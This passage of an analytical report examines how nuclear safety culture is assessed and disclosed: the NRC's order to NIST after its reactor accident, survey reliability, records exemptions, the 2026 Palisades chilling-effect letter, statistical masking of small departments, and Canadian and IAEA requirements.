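- send the NRC the first assessment within six months of awarding the contract, and either accept each recommendation or justify rejecting it
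- tell its staff the results, in a statement that the NRC had reviewed in draft
- have the consultant repeat the assessment twice, about a year apart, and send the NRC each report within 30 days

NIST also had to create an employee concerns program and a monitoring panel, and to explain the accident at a public conference. *NBSR Recovery*, a set of conference slides (Newton, 2023), listed the first assessment as drafted and under review, and safety culture training for leaders as awaiting its results.

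The order had two weak points. It required the consultant to help NIST carry out the recommendations, so the second and third assessments would partly be assessments of the consultant's own work. The Millstone contract was meant to keep its overseers from taking such follow-on work. The order also let NIST restart the reactor before finishing any assessment. The NRC authorised the restart on 10 March 2023, more than three weeks before the consultants began their main round of interviews, and gave up the leverage it had used at Millstone.

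### A survey its own authors did not trust

Quinn, Coyle and colleagues (2023), in *Independent Third-Party Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment*, covered the reactor's operations and engineering staff and the groups responsible for radiation protection and safety. They ran an anonymous survey of 79 statements from 24 February to 10 March. In April they spent two weeks on site. They held 23 interviews and 14 focus groups, reviewed nine programs and watched people work, including during a reactor startup. NIST had run a survey of its own in 2021, without interviews:

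| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff invited | 54 | 57 |
| Surveys returned | 53 (98%) | 55 (96%) |
| Average score, from 1 to 5 | 4.13 | 4.10 |
| Lowest average for any statement | 2.15 | 3.25 |
| Highest average for any statement | 4.85 | 4.67 |
| Written comments | 88 | 15 |

The response rate was much higher than the 48 percent in INPO's 2010 survey, but the answers were still unreliable. Many people, including some managers, gave the top score to all or nearly all of the 79 statements. A few gave mostly ones and twos. When the consultants set aside the most extreme respondents, the remaining scores were closer to the less favourable views they heard in interviews.

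The widest gap between the survey and the interviews and focus groups concerned the term "nuclear safety culture". In the survey, 89 percent of respondents agreed that they understood it. The consultants asked 57 people in interviews and focus groups what it meant, and accepted only two of their answers. This was a strict test, since someone can report a fault without fear and still be unable to define safety culture. But the result shows that people had agreed with a statement about themselves without thinking hard about it.

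Quinn and colleagues also thought the averages were suspiciously high, well above those they had seen at power plants with average performance. That argument is weaker, because INPO's industry average of 5.61 on a 7-point scale converts to about 4.07 on a 5-point scale, almost the same as NIST's score. The comparison is rough, since the surveys asked different questions.

The timing may have pushed the scores up. The NRC held a public meeting about the restart while the survey was open, and authorised the restart on the day the survey closed. Staff who wanted the reactor running again had a reason to answer favourably. The interviews took place after the NRC had authorised the restart.

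The consultants rated the safety culture "marginally effective". They gave three of the nine supporting programs the same rating and rated the other six not effective, mostly because the programs were new or unfinished. Several people had described a possibly "toxic" relationship between the operations staff and the group that looks after instruments and controls, and the first of the consultants' 12 recommendations was to repair it. The consultants also found that NIST had not corrected most of the problems from a 2012 review by the International Atomic Energy Agency, including poor procedures, which contributed to the 2021 accident.

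### The response and the later rounds

The NRC released the first report in its public library as *Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment and Response* on 3 August 2023, although the order did not require publication. The *Second Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment Report* followed on 25 June 2024 and the *Third Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment Report* on 7 July 2025.

Readers can therefore compare the advice with what managers did about it. In its response to the first report, NIST (2023) said it had already consulted its human resources office and ombuds about the conflict between the two groups. It had not yet acted on three of the 12 recommendations, including one to assess the attitudes and leadership of the crew chiefs, who run the operating shifts.

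The third assessment ran from 10 March to 30 May 2025. Adams (2025), the centre's director, told the NRC in his covering letter that it contained 19 strengths and positive observations, and 14 areas that needed improvement or attention. These totals are hard to interpret because each combines two categories. In the first assessment, an "area for improvement" needed significant work, while an "area in need of attention" already did its basic job.

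NIST's web page *Integrated Safety Culture at NCNR* (2026) states that the centre has completed every action in the order and that the three assessments show significant improvement. A National Academies panel that visited in May 2025 partly supports this. Its report, *An Assessment of the NIST Center for Neutron Research* (2026), found significant progress in safety culture, with better communication and more willingness to identify problems. But the panel met only a few operators and was reviewing the whole research centre, so it had limited ability to detect fear of raising concerns. It also found that shortages of money and staff had led operators to look for the cheapest approach to safety rather than the best.

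### How a survey report stays out of public view

The outcome for most survey reports depends on whether the company hands the NRC a copy. Under section 2.390 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, documents that a licensee submits normally become public unless an exemption applies. The exemptions largely follow those in the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request the records of a federal agency. (The NRC has been rewriting its regulations, so details may change.)

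Companies are most likely to use the exemption for confidential business information, often called proprietary information. A company must request the exemption, mark the passages it wants withheld and give its reasons in a sworn statement. The NRC considers, among other things, whether the company has kept the information confidential and whether releasing it would harm the company's competitive position. A consultant such as Synergy has a fair claim to protect its questionnaire and its database of other plants' scores, because it sells them. A plant has a weaker claim to protect its own staff's answers, because it is hard to see what a competitor would gain from knowing that the plant's maintenance workers distrust their managers.

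A separate exemption covers personnel files and similar records whose release would clearly invade someone's privacy without good reason. The agency can usually delete names and other identifying details and release the rest.

These exemptions matter only if the NRC has a copy of the report. A privately owned power company is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and a document that an inspector reads on site and leaves there does not normally become an NRC record. In its guidance for inspections at troubled plants, the NRC tells the team to "obtain access" to earlier safety culture assessments, which it can do without taking copies. The public then has to rely on the inspection report, and the inspectors decide what to include in it. The report can still be informative, as at Watts Bar in 2017, when inspectors published several of the survey figures that TVA had misread.

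The wording of an order can therefore determine, years in advance, whether the public may read the survey results. A 2009 order required TVA to make its results "available" to the NRC, while Davis-Besse and NIST had to send the agency their reports.

INPO's evaluations have further protection because INPO shares them with plants in confidence, and a court has upheld the NRC's right to keep similar material secret. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a public interest group sought reports on events at nuclear plants that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC. A federal appeals court ruled that an agency may withhold commercial information it receives voluntarily if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. The reasoning is that INPO could otherwise stop sharing its reports. As a result, the public has the least access to the evaluations that cover the most plants.

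### TVA's three requests

TVA is a federal body, and its inspector general published NTD's report on Watts Bar himself, so TVA could not keep the document on site. TVA asked him to withhold three kinds of material, and his office answered each request differently in a memorandum of 19 April 2017.

TVA first claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. The inspector general asked TVA to identify the passages it considered privileged and explain why they were legal advice, but TVA declined. He thought the privilege was meant for court cases and freedom of information requests, and doubted that it applied to an inspector general's report. But he did not want to give away a right that TVA might later assert, so he removed all possibly privileged material from the public version and the copies for congressional committees. He then asked TVA's board to waive the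 privilege, and the board hired its own lawyer to advise it.

TVA probably benefited from refusing to be specific. The NRC's rule for business information requires a company to mark what it wants withheld and justify it, but here the inspector general had to guess, and he guessed cautiously. The subject also mattered because one of NTD's criticisms concerned how TVA's lawyers had told staff to use the word "chilled".

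The inspector general found the second request, about proprietary information, reasonable. He removed this material from the public version but left it in the copies for Congress, which does not treat such a transfer as a public release. The public report still shows where Watts Bar ranked in the industry.

He refused the third request, to withhold what employees had said in interviews and written in surveys. The law required him to protect their identities, and he also wanted to prevent retaliation and keep people willing to use his hotline. But in his view "maintaining anonymity does not preclude using the information without attribution". His staff had removed names and any details that might reasonably identify a cooperating employee.

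This rule is sensible but harder to follow than it sounds, because a detailed story can reveal who told it to people who were there, even without a name. The risk is greater at a small site like NIST's reactor, where Quinn and colleagues surveyed only 57 people. They printed a remark that a past manager had been "the antithesis of Nuclear Safety Culture" and had driven many people to retire. Most colleagues could probably name the manager. The speaker was better protected, because the consultants printed only comments that other people had corroborated. An assessor can set a minimum group size for scores, but there is no equally simple rule for comments.

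### Whether secrecy makes people more honest

The case for keeping results private is that workers will be franker and managers less defensive. NEI makes a similar argument about discussions among a plant's senior managers. Publishing the score also gives executives a reason to want a good one, and they may put pressure on the workers who take the survey.

The stalled survey at the Savannah River Site showed that workers there were worried about their own managers seeing their individual answers. A company can protect those answers completely and still publish the totals.

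The evidence that publishing totals makes workers less frank is much weaker. Written comments fell from 88 in NIST's own survey to 15 in the one the consultants later ran for a report to the NRC, which would fit that claim. But staff may also have been tired of surveys or have saved their comments for the interviews. The consultants found interviewees open and forthcoming a few weeks later, even though their comments were going into the same report.

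Keeping results private did not prevent pressure either. The senior leader at Watts Bar reportedly wanted a manager disciplined over his staff's survey answers, even though TVA had not published the results.

### Whether publication makes managers act

The argument for publication is that managers find it harder to ignore a bad result when employees, neighbours, journalists and legislators can read it. Watts Bar is the best example. While few people outside TVA knew of Synergy's 2013 results, TVA's corrective actions spared the senior managers whom staff had blamed. The inspector general showed TVA a first draft of NTD's report in August 2016, and by April 2017 TVA said it had taken or begun corrective actions. The day before the inspector general issued the final version, the chair of TVA's board told him that it was hiring the outside expert he had requested.

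That sequence fits the argument but does not prove it, because the NRC was also inspecting the plant and demanding answers throughout. The same is true of Millstone, where Little Harbor criticised managers at public meetings while the NRC kept the reactors shut.

Other cases suggest that publication alone achieves little. At the Hanford waste plant, many groups had changed little two years after DOE published its harsh 2012 assessment. NIST's consultants warned in 2023 that the reactor had too few operators. In 2025 it had 13 licensed operators but needed 15 for five full shifts, and the National Academies panel doubted that the budget would support them. Managers were recruiting but had trouble matching what power companies pay.

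Requiring NIST to answer each recommendation in writing may matter more than publication. NIST requested the 2012 review itself, then left most of the findings uncorrected for a decade. After the 2023 assessment, NIST had to tell the NRC within months what it would do about each of the 12 recommendations. The NRC published the answer, so outsiders could see which three NIST had not started.

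## Palisades, 2026: two chilled departments in a plant where most staff felt free to speak

On 13 October 2026 the NRC told Holtec International in a "Chilling Effect Letter" that two departments at its Palisades plant had a chilled work environment, and asked for a plan to have outsiders evaluate the work environment there (NRC, 2026). Palisades is a single 805-megawatt reactor at Covert, Michigan. Its previous owner, Entergy, closed it in May 2022 and transferred the licence to Holtec for dismantling, but Holtec, which had never operated a nuclear power plant, soon decided to restart it instead. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) describes Palisades as the first US reactor due to return from decommissioning.

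### What the inspectors found

The NRC opened its inspection because of information from its routine inspections and "other avenues", which probably included allegations. It counted 12 allegations from onsite sources at Palisades in the first nine months of 2026, up from one in all of 2022. No other reactor site had as many in 2026. The inspection began on 20 July, so the inspectors' presence may have prompted some of the allegations.

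The NRC was also watching Palisades unusually closely because of the restart. The American Nuclear Society's *RIC session addresses reactor restarts* reports a total of more than 5,400 hours of direct inspection. That is over four times what the NRC's reduced programme now allots to a two-reactor site in a year, so a similar problem at an ordinary plant could easily go unnoticed for longer.

The manager of the NRC's safety culture programme and two other inspectors reviewed records, watched people work and interviewed staff under Inspection Procedure 93100, finishing on 3 September. The NRC's letter, *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), reports no violations and no significant safety problems. But in the supply chain and quality assurance departments, the inspectors found signs that employees hesitated to raise safety concerns "using all available avenues" for fear of retaliation.

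This wording doesn't rule out that some of these employees would use one channel but not another. A buyer might tell a supervisor about a questionable part but be afraid to take it higher. If a survey asked only whether staff would report a safety concern, that buyer could honestly answer yes.

The NRC also wrote that Palisades' leaders had opportunities to notice the trouble through the corrective action program, the employee concerns program and other sources. Any steps they had taken by the time of the inspection had not worked.

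Supply chain staff buy the plant's parts and services, and quality assurance staff audit its safety-related work. Both jobs often require them to object to things, such as a supplier's paperwork or how another department followed a procedure. Those objections matter more than usual at a plant that has needed as many repairs as Palisades. In 2025 Holtec found cracks in thousands of tubes in the steam generator system, according to Michigan Public (2026). Quality assurance was also the chilled department at Wolf Creek in 2013.

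The NRC argued that other safeguards, such as independent verification of work, supervision and cooperation between departments, kept the plant safe. That is reasonable up to a point, since a nuclear plant should never depend on one group of people. But quality assurance is itself a check on other departments, and supervision is a poor safeguard if staff fear their supervisors.

The letter also described Palisades staff as following procedures and understanding their duty to pause when unsure. But six weeks earlier, the NRC had published an inspection report about elevated airborne radiation in one work area in February. According to Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* (2026), workers repeatedly failed to alert a radiation protection manager, and nobody wrote condition reports when the criteria for stopping work were met.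 The NRC graded both violations Green, the lowest level. These are not evidence that staff feared raising concerns, but they make it hard to fully accept the letter's general praise.

### The restart goes ahead

The NRC wrote that it "maintains confidence" that the chilled departments would not affect the planned restart. It had kept Millstone's reactors shut until the work environment improved, but it announced in advance that it did not intend to use the restart as leverage at Palisades.

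This choice was reasonable because the problem was confined to two departments and the inspectors had found no violation. Separating the evaluation from the restart may also produce more honest answers, because staff at Palisades can report fear without expecting to delay the restart. Millstone's employees knew that reporting it would keep their plant closed.

The drawback is that the reactor may be running before anyone knows how far the fear extends. Holtec's plan was due by 12 November, and the NRC wanted a meeting about two weeks after receiving it. The evaluation was to start only after Holtec had written the plan. Holtec's contract requires it to begin supplying power by March 2027. By 30 November it had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies and put the reactor in cold shutdown, with the cooling system at atmospheric pressure and below 200°F (93°C). It still had to test the control and safety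 systems, heat and pressurise the cooling system, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid. Holtec's announcement, as World Nuclear News reported it, covered these steps but did not mention the letter or the plan. The restart still needs NRC approvals, so the agency could change its mind if the evaluators find something worse.

### What critics and defenders made of the letter

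The plant had other problems when the NRC sent the letter. Holtec had begun loading fuel on 30 August, while the inspectors were still at work, and on 21 September it announced a halt because a fuel assembly had tilted over. The NRC approved a plan to retrieve the assembly the same week it sent the letter, as gHale (2026) reported in *Plan OK’d to Move Tilted Nuclear Fuel Assembly*. Nine of 15 candidates had also failed the reactor operator licensing exam that summer.

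Opponents of the restart linked all these problems. NEIS's *"Nuclear Amateur Hour" Results in Trifecta of Problems* (2026), a press release from an Illinois anti-nuclear group, listed the tilted fuel, the failed examinations and the NRC's alleged disregard for outside experts. It also reprinted a statement by another group, Don't Waste Michigan, with "Worker Big Chill" in the headline. Gundersen (2026), one of the outside experts, complained in *An Open Letter to the US Congress on the Current Crisis* that the NRC had ignored or rebuffed his safety concerns for three years.

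Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, blamed pressure on Holtec. She called the company a "newbie" at running power plants and said it might face financial and political demands to finish quickly, according to nuclear-news' *Fall, fuel rod mishap and failed exams plague US nuclear revival effort* (2026), which reprints a Financial Times article. Holtec has about $2.2 billion in government support for the project, and in September it postponed a share offering. Holtec replied that it took the NRC's findings seriously, that a strong safety-conscious work environment was "fundamental to our culture", and that it had not rushed. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think-tank, saw the episode as a sign that oversight was working.

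Macfarlane's explanation is plausible, because schedule pressure also preceded the trouble at Watts Bar. But everyone at Palisades works to the same deadline, and most told inspectors they could speak freely. Pressure alone does not explain why two departments differed from the rest, so the evaluators will need to look at how those departments' managers behave. Stein has a point about detection, but whether the oversight works also depends on what Holtec does next.

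### How the request differs from the one to Watts Bar

The NRC reused much of the letter it had sent TVA about Watts Bar in March 2016. In both cases it asked the company to tell the workforce about the letter, explain how it would keep performance acceptable in the meantime, check other departments, and measure whether its corrective actions worked. The important differences concern who does the assessment and how:

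| | Watts Bar, 2016 | Palisades, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chilled group | Operations | Supply chain and quality assurance |
| Effect on the plant | People outside the control room had influenced operators and affected how they ran the plant | Other safeguards protect the plant; restart not affected |
| Who should assess the work environment | TVA, using people independent of the affected department | An independent organisation with experience of such assessments at nuclear sites |
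| Recent company surveys | Could form part of the assessment | Not mentioned |
| Number of people to question | Not specified | Enough, from a wide enough range of staff, to support meaningful conclusions |
| Due within 30 days | A plan of action for the whole problem | A plan for the evaluation, written before it begins |

In 2016, the NRC largely let TVA decide how to run its review. TVA put the plant's own licensing director on its first review team, misread its existing survey data and concluded that only operations had a problem. If Holtec follows the NRC's request, it cannot use its own managers as evaluators. The NRC will also see the plan before the interviews start, in time to object if the sample is too small or leaves out an important group.

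Holtec still chooses and pays the evaluators, though, and the NRC did not ask to approve the firm. In its letter, the NRC asked only for the plan, not for the evaluators' report or data. It promised to make Holtec's response public, but the public may never read the report unless Holtec submits that too. The NRC also requested these steps rather than ordering them, and without a violation it had no obvious basis for a binding settlement like NIST's.

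### How a good site score can hide two frightened departments

Some Palisades staff had also been afraid to raise concerns in 2014, when Entergy ran the plant. The NRC found that year that safety culture had improved in some areas. But 29 security officers told the agency they were not comfortable raising safety concerns because they feared retaliation from their supervisors, according to Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulators flag concerns over safety culture among security officers at Palisades* (2014). A single plant-wide survey figure could easily have shown the improvement and hidden the officers' fear.

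An invented plant with 600 staff shows why. Forty of them work in two chilled departments, where 60 percent are afraid to raise concerns. Elsewhere, 4 percent are afraid. If everyone answers honestly, the results are:

| Group | Staff | Afraid | Not afraid | Favourable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chilled departments | 40 | 24 | 16 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 560 | 22 | 538 | 96% |
| Whole site | 600 | 46 | 554 | 92% |

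The site score is an average in which each department counts according to its size. If *w* is the share of staff who work in the chilled departments, *d* the share of those people who are afraid, and *r* the share who are afraid elsewhere, then the share afraid across the site is:

*w* × *d* + (1 − *w*) × *r*

Here *w* is 40 divided by 600, or about 0.067, so if fear in the two departments rises by ten percentage points, the site score falls by only about two-thirds of a point. At Watts Bar, TVA wanted more than 90 percent of answers on key questions to be favourable. The invented plant would comfortably meet that standard. If all 40 people in the chilled departments were afraid, the site would score 89.7 percent, just below the standard.

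Tracking the site-wide score over time would not help much either. If the two departments had been as healthy as the rest of the plant a year earlier, the site would have scored 96 percent then and 92 percent now. Managers could easily attribute the four-point drop to a tiring outage.

A survey of a random sample is even weaker. With a sample and response rate like those of INPO's 2010 survey, about seven of the roughly 100 people invited at the invented plant would work in the chilled departments, and about three of them would reply. Three answers are too few to draw a conclusion from, and a site-wide report would not show them separately.

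### When frightened people do not answer

The example assumes that everyone responds, but people who are afraid of their managers may also be afraid of the survey. Suppose nine of the 15 staff in one of the chilled departments are afraid, and only three of those nine fill in the questionnaire, while all six of their unafraid colleagues do.

| | All staff | Those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid | 9 | 3 |
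| Not afraid | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |
| Share afraid | 60% | 33% |

The survey has made the department look much healthier than it is. The nine answers don't show what the other six people think, but an assessor can work out the possible range. If none of the six is afraid, the true figure is three out of 15, or 20 percent. If all six are, it is nine out of 15, or 60 percent. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting 33 percent.

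The score for the whole site can also rise when frightened staff don't respond. Suppose that only a third of the frightened staff across the invented plant reply, and everyone else does. The survey then gets 569 replies, of which 15 report fear, and the favourable score rises from 92 to 97 percent. Most assessors would be very pleased with the response rate of 95 percent, even though two-thirds of the frightened staff are missing. A high response rate is therefore not enough to show that a survey has reached the staff who are afraid.

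### Why small departments disappear from the results

Survey firms commonly withhold results for groups below a minimum size. If the minimum is ten replies, the department of 15 in the example gets no published result because it returned only nine. With one more reply from a frightened employee, the report would have shown that four out of ten respondents were afraid. The department missed the minimum because frightened employees didn't reply, but a manager who sees the blank may assume that the department is just small.

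The minimum helps keep individual answers private. If three people answer and all three report fear, their manager knows what each of them said. Unanimous answers are less likely with ten or more replies, but if all ten people in a group report fear, the manager still knows what each of them said.

Withholding one department's result may not hide it either. Suppose 70 people in a division of four departments return questionnaires, and six report fear. The firm publishes the division's totals and the results for the three larger departments, where 61 people responded and three reported fear. Anyone can subtract to find that three of the nine respondents in the fourth department reported fear. To prevent this, the firm has to withhold a second department's results too, which removes still more detail.

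### Finding small groups without exposing them

The simplest remedy is to invite everyone in a small department, rather than a sample, and to break down the results by department. But each additional personal question makes people easier to identify. If a survey also asks for age in four bands, length of service in four bands and gender, there are 32 possible combinations, more than twice the number of people in a department of 15. Many of those people would be the only one with their combination. At Watts Bar, such questions were one reason staff doubted that surveys were anonymous. An assessor looking for chilled departments should ask for little personal information beyond the respondent's department.

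Combining small departments protects staff better but can hide a problem in one of them. If an assessor merges the department of 15 with a healthy one of 30 where one person is afraid, the share of frightened staff falls from 60 to 22 percent. The assessor can instead combine two years of answers from the same department. This keeps the departments separate, but some staff may have left by the time the figures appear, and the rest will have waited an extra year.

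Response rates by department give useful information and barely reduce anonymity. If 60 percent of one department responds and 95 percent of the rest of the plant does, an assessor should ask why, even without seeing any answers. But a department manager who sees a low rate may start pressing people to respond, so the firm should give these figures to the assessor first, and to managers only after the survey has closed.

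Another remedy is to ask people about their colleagues. At Watts Bar, such a question revealed trouble among shift workers who had all said they would report a safety concern themselves. In the invented department, the six people who are not afraid could reveal the fear of the nine who are. Managers learn less about the person answering, but the answers are less precise, because 12 people may all be thinking of the same incident.

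An outside assessor can also look at every department's answers, however few there are, and tell the company only which departments need attention. This avoids publishing small numbers, but it cannot keep the department secret, because the company has to know where to act. In a department where nine of 15 people are afraid, a manager who suspects any one of the 15 has a better than even chance of being right. The company therefore has to watch for retaliation there after the survey, and has good reason to review proposed disciplinary actions in that department with particular care.

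Assessors can also watch people at work, as the NRC does in its own assessments at troubled plants, without asking anyone to confide in them. This method suits control rooms and maintenance crews better than supply chain and quality assurance, where people do much of their work at a desk.

Interviews are probably the best way to examine departments this small. The NRC normally considers it enough to speak to 10 to 20 percent of a work group, which would be four to eight of the 40 people in the invented departments. If an assessor picks four at random, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one is afraid. But that person still has to admit it, and colleagues will notice who went to the interview. If the NRC later investigates something that only four people could have described, managers may guess who talked.

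Interviewing everyone removes most of that risk, because nobody is singled out. Two interviewers could finish 40 half-hour interviews in two days. The NRC asked Holtec for enough interviews or surveys to support meaningful conclusions, and in departments this small that could reasonably mean all the staff.

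## Canada's required self-assessments and the guidance of the International Atomic Energy Agency

The NRC asked for an outside evaluation at Palisades after its inspectors found signs of fear in two departments. In Canada, a nuclear power plant whose licence includes the regulator's safety culture document must assess its safety culture at least every five years, even if nothing has gone wrong. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) published that document, *REGDOC-2.1.2, Safety Culture*, in April 2018. The CNSC's *Document History of REGDOC-2.1.2, Safety Culture* lists no later edition.

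CNSC staff defended the document as a preventive measure, citing inquiries into the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Lac-Mégantic rail disaster, all of which identified safety culture as one cause. Those inquiries are good evidence that culture matters, but they examined only organisations that had already failed, so they can't show whether a scheduled assessment would have found the problems in time.

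### Who has to do what

The obligations depend on the type of licence:

- Nuclear power plants must put their commitment to safety culture in their governing documents and carry out the assessments.
- Uranium mines and mills, and the other major facilities that Canada calls Class I, must document their commitment but need not carry out assessments.
- Smaller licensees, such as users of radioactive substances, have no formal duties under the document.

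None of this binds an existing plant until the CNSC includes it in the licence or in the supporting documents that form the "licensing basis". After that, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks guidance. An operator may depart from the guidance, but the CNSC expects it to explain how its own approach meets the requirement.

The CNSC can add new documents when a licence is renewed. When Ontario Power Generation (OPG) applied to renew the licence for its Darlington plant, CNSC staff asked it for plans to implement certain standards and regulatory documents. OPG could instead justify treating a document as guidance, so operators have some room to argue about which documents will bind them.

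Canadian regulations also require an applicant for a Class I licence to describe how it will promote and support safety culture. Workers must promptly tell their employer or supervisor if they believe there may be a significant increase in risk. In the United States, the NRC dropped a passage about a similar duty from its 1996 policy statement, and in 2003 its Commission refused to write a rule on work environments.

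### What counts as an assessment

The CNSC requires each assessment to be "comprehensive, systematic and rigorous", and explains these words in its guidance. A comprehensive assessment covers the whole organisation or a wide range of jobs and departments, and combines quantitative and qualitative evidence. A systematic assessment allows a reader to trace each conclusion and corrective action back to the data. A rigorous assessment limits bias and describes its methods well enough for someone else to repeat them.

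The guidance lists five methods: surveys, interviews, focus groups, observation and document review. Operators can hire outsiders or use their own staff for the assessment, but they usually do both. The CNSC considers it best practice to include someone from another licensee or industry.

Operators may keep their own list of safety culture traits if they match it to the CNSC's five characteristics. The CNSC illustrates these with 44 indicators, ranging from housekeeping to the protection of sensitive information. Only one mentions freedom from reprisal for reporting concerns. An operator could therefore carry out a thorough assessment and learn little about whether people were afraid to speak up.

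### How the regulator gave up the reports

The CNSC itself carried out 11 safety culture assessments between 1997 and 2009, according to *REGDOC-2.1.2 Safety Culture*, its 2018 slides for the commissioners. The CNSC's 2012 discussion paper, *Safety Culture for Nuclear Licensees*, noted that licensees differed in how and to what extent they assessed themselves.

The CNSC published a draft of REGDOC-2.1.2 in 2016 that would have required an assessment every three years and a summary report to the regulator. Thirteen respondents, including plant operators and trade unions, sent 169 comments. Some objected that every three years was too often, and that the regulator should not receive the results because reporting them outside the company could have a "chilling effect" on employees' answers.

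The CNSC gave way on both points. It said five years would give operators more flexibility to carry out an assessment, analyse the results and make improvements. The French text of its *Consultation Report* states that it removed the reporting requirement, but the English text does not mention this. REGDOC-2.1.2 now asks operators to share results with their workforce as far as possible. It does not tell them to send anything to the CNSC, though a plant's licence or the separate reporting rules for power plants could.

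The objection about frankness deserved some weight, but staff at the NIST reactor had spoken openly to consultants who were reporting to the NRC. The CNSC could have asked for the summary and still protected individual answers. Without the summary, a plant could get results as bad as those at Watts Bar in 2013 and the regulator might not hear of them for years.

### What the public can see

Canadians learn little about these assessments from the regulator's annual review of power plants. The CNSC's *Regulatory Oversight Report for Canadian Nuclear Power Generating Sites for 2024* (2025) rates every site "satisfactory" in all 14 areas of safety. Safety culture falls under management systems, and Darlington's section on that area describes a warning letter to OPG about procurement for a medical isotope project. It does not give a response rate, a survey score or the date of the plant's last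 safety culture assessment. The CNSC spreads its checks over a cycle of about five years, so it may not have examined safety culture in 2024.

In August 2016 the CNSC's commissioners told staff to set up a formal way for the regulator to assess its own staff "as soon as practicable", and CNSC (2018) describes the first attempt. The organisers picked six themes from earlier staff surveys, town hall meetings and management meetings. According to CNSC slides, they then held ten focus groups with 117 participants, who filled in a survey and discussed the themes one by one. Choosing the themes in advance kept the discussions focused, but the focus groups could easily have missed any problem that the earlier surveys had missed.

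### The international standards

The CNSC drew on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency. The IAEA's safety requirements use the word "shall", its safety guides use "should" to recommend ways of meeting those requirements, and its safety reports carry less authority than either (Rzentkowski, 2016). The IAEA does not license power plants, so its requirements generally bind an operator only if the operator's own country adopts them.

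The main requirements are in the IAEA's *Leadership and Management for Safety* (2016), known as GSR Part 2. Its Requirements 13 and 14 cover measurement, assessment and improvement, and IAEA (2025) is a draft guide to meeting the standard. The standard that GSR Part 2 replaced required managers at every level to carry out self-assessments that covered improvement of the safety culture.

The practical instructions are in the IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016), number 83 in its series of safety reports. It offers expert opinion and has no binding force. It divides an assessment into nine steps:

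1. Senior managers agree on the scope, commit staff and time, and involve the unions.
2. The organisation trains a team, typically 8 to 12 people from all levels, with at least one safety culture specialist.
3. The team plans its methods and tests the arrangements, such as how it will run the questionnaire.
4. Managers explain the purpose to the workforce and stress that this is not an audit.
5. The team gathers information without interpreting or judging it.
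6. It analyses the results of each method separately, combines them, and then compares the whole with the IAEA's picture of a strong safety culture.
7. It summarises the findings, usually in a report.
8. It presents them to senior managers, who then discuss them with the workforce.
9. Managers and staff work out what to change.

The IAEA recommends a follow-up 6 to 18 months later to see whether the changes are working. It describes two to three years between full assessments as typical, so Canada's legal minimum requires them much less often than is normal. American plants also conduct them more often than Canada requires, every two years, on their industry's instructions.

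### Describing before judging

The IAEA wants the team to finish a written description of the culture before anyone rates it. At Davis-Besse, for example, observers noticed that junior staff rarely challenged assumptions in meetings with senior people. This describes the culture, whereas saying that the plant lacked a questioning attitude judges it against a standard. An assessor who starts with the standard may notice only what fits its headings, and managers tend to become defensive when they feel they are being rated.

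A finished description could also protect against editing. If TVA had been required to keep the investigators' account of the operators' answers separate from its own verdict, it would have been harder to change "chilled" to "degraded" unnoticed. But the IAEA's guidance leaves the whole process inside the company, so outsiders would not necessarily compare the two documents.

### Why a questionnaire is not enough

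The IAEA insists on several methods because each has a different weakness:

| Method | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | How the organisation intends to work | Staff may have written the documents mainly to satisfy outsiders |
| Questionnaire | Comparing groups and tracking change | Shows symptoms but may miss causes; figures can look more precise than they are |
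| Observation | How people actually behave at work | People act differently when someone is watching |
| Focus group | How colleagues discuss an issue and who dominates | Peer pressure can silence people |
| Interview | The reasons behind someone's views | It is not anonymous, and the interviewer may seem to represent management |

The IAEA warns that a response rate below 70 percent can further weaken a questionnaire's validity. By that measure, INPO's 2010 survey (48 percent) and the 2015 survey of Hanford contractor staff (51 percent) were both doubtful. The threshold is only a rough guide, though, because the NIST reactor's survey was unreliable despite a response rate of 96 percent.

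Two other pieces of IAEA advice are harder to accept. The IAEA tells organisations not to use assessment results to compare themselves with others, because every culture is unique. But TVA got a clear warning about Watts Bar from Synergy's industry rankings. The IAEA also says that assessments should be part of a cycle of learning "rather than inputs to a corrective action process", so that managers don't respond to a cultural problem with another training course. At Watts Bar, however, nobody tracked the issues that TVA left out of its corrective action program. The CNSC is more practical and suggests using existing corrective action systems to follow up on findings.

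Self-assessment also depends on trust. The IAEA favors it because staff know the plant, gain skills and feel responsible for the results. A team of colleagues may be good at explaining why two departments don't cooperate, but it is much less likely to hear that a manager punishes people who complain, particularly if that manager's superiors appointed the team. Some maintenance workers at Watts Bar would not even talk to their company's interviewers.

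### The IAEA's own review teams

The IAEA recognises that an organisation examining itself will be biased, and advises those new to self-assessment to bring in outside help. The agency also assesses safety culture during its Operational Safety Review Team missions to power plants and through a separate service, the Independent Safety Culture Assessment, which uses a common model of the traits of a healthy culture. World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* reports that the agency began work in 2016 to reconcile several sets of guidelines that were similar in intent but organised differently. Canadian respondents had complained that such differences were confusing.

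A visiting team does not answer to the plant's managers, so workers have less reason to think it is listening on their behalf. But it knows less about the plant and takes much of its expertise away when it leaves. It also cannot make anyone act on its findings. NIST, for example, did not correct most of the problems that its 2012 IAEA review found.

### Waiting for the calendar or for trouble

The Canadian and American regulators differ on more than timing:

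| | CNSC | NRC | IAEA guidance on self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an assessment | Five years at most since the last one | Poor performance, signs of fear, or a settlement after a violation | Typically two to three years since the last one |
| Legal force | Binding once it is part of the licence | Binding if an order requires it; otherwise usually a request | None by itself |
| Who assesses | The operator's staff, outsiders or both | Usually a firm the company hires; at plants in serious trouble, the NRC as well | A trained team of staff, with outside help at first |
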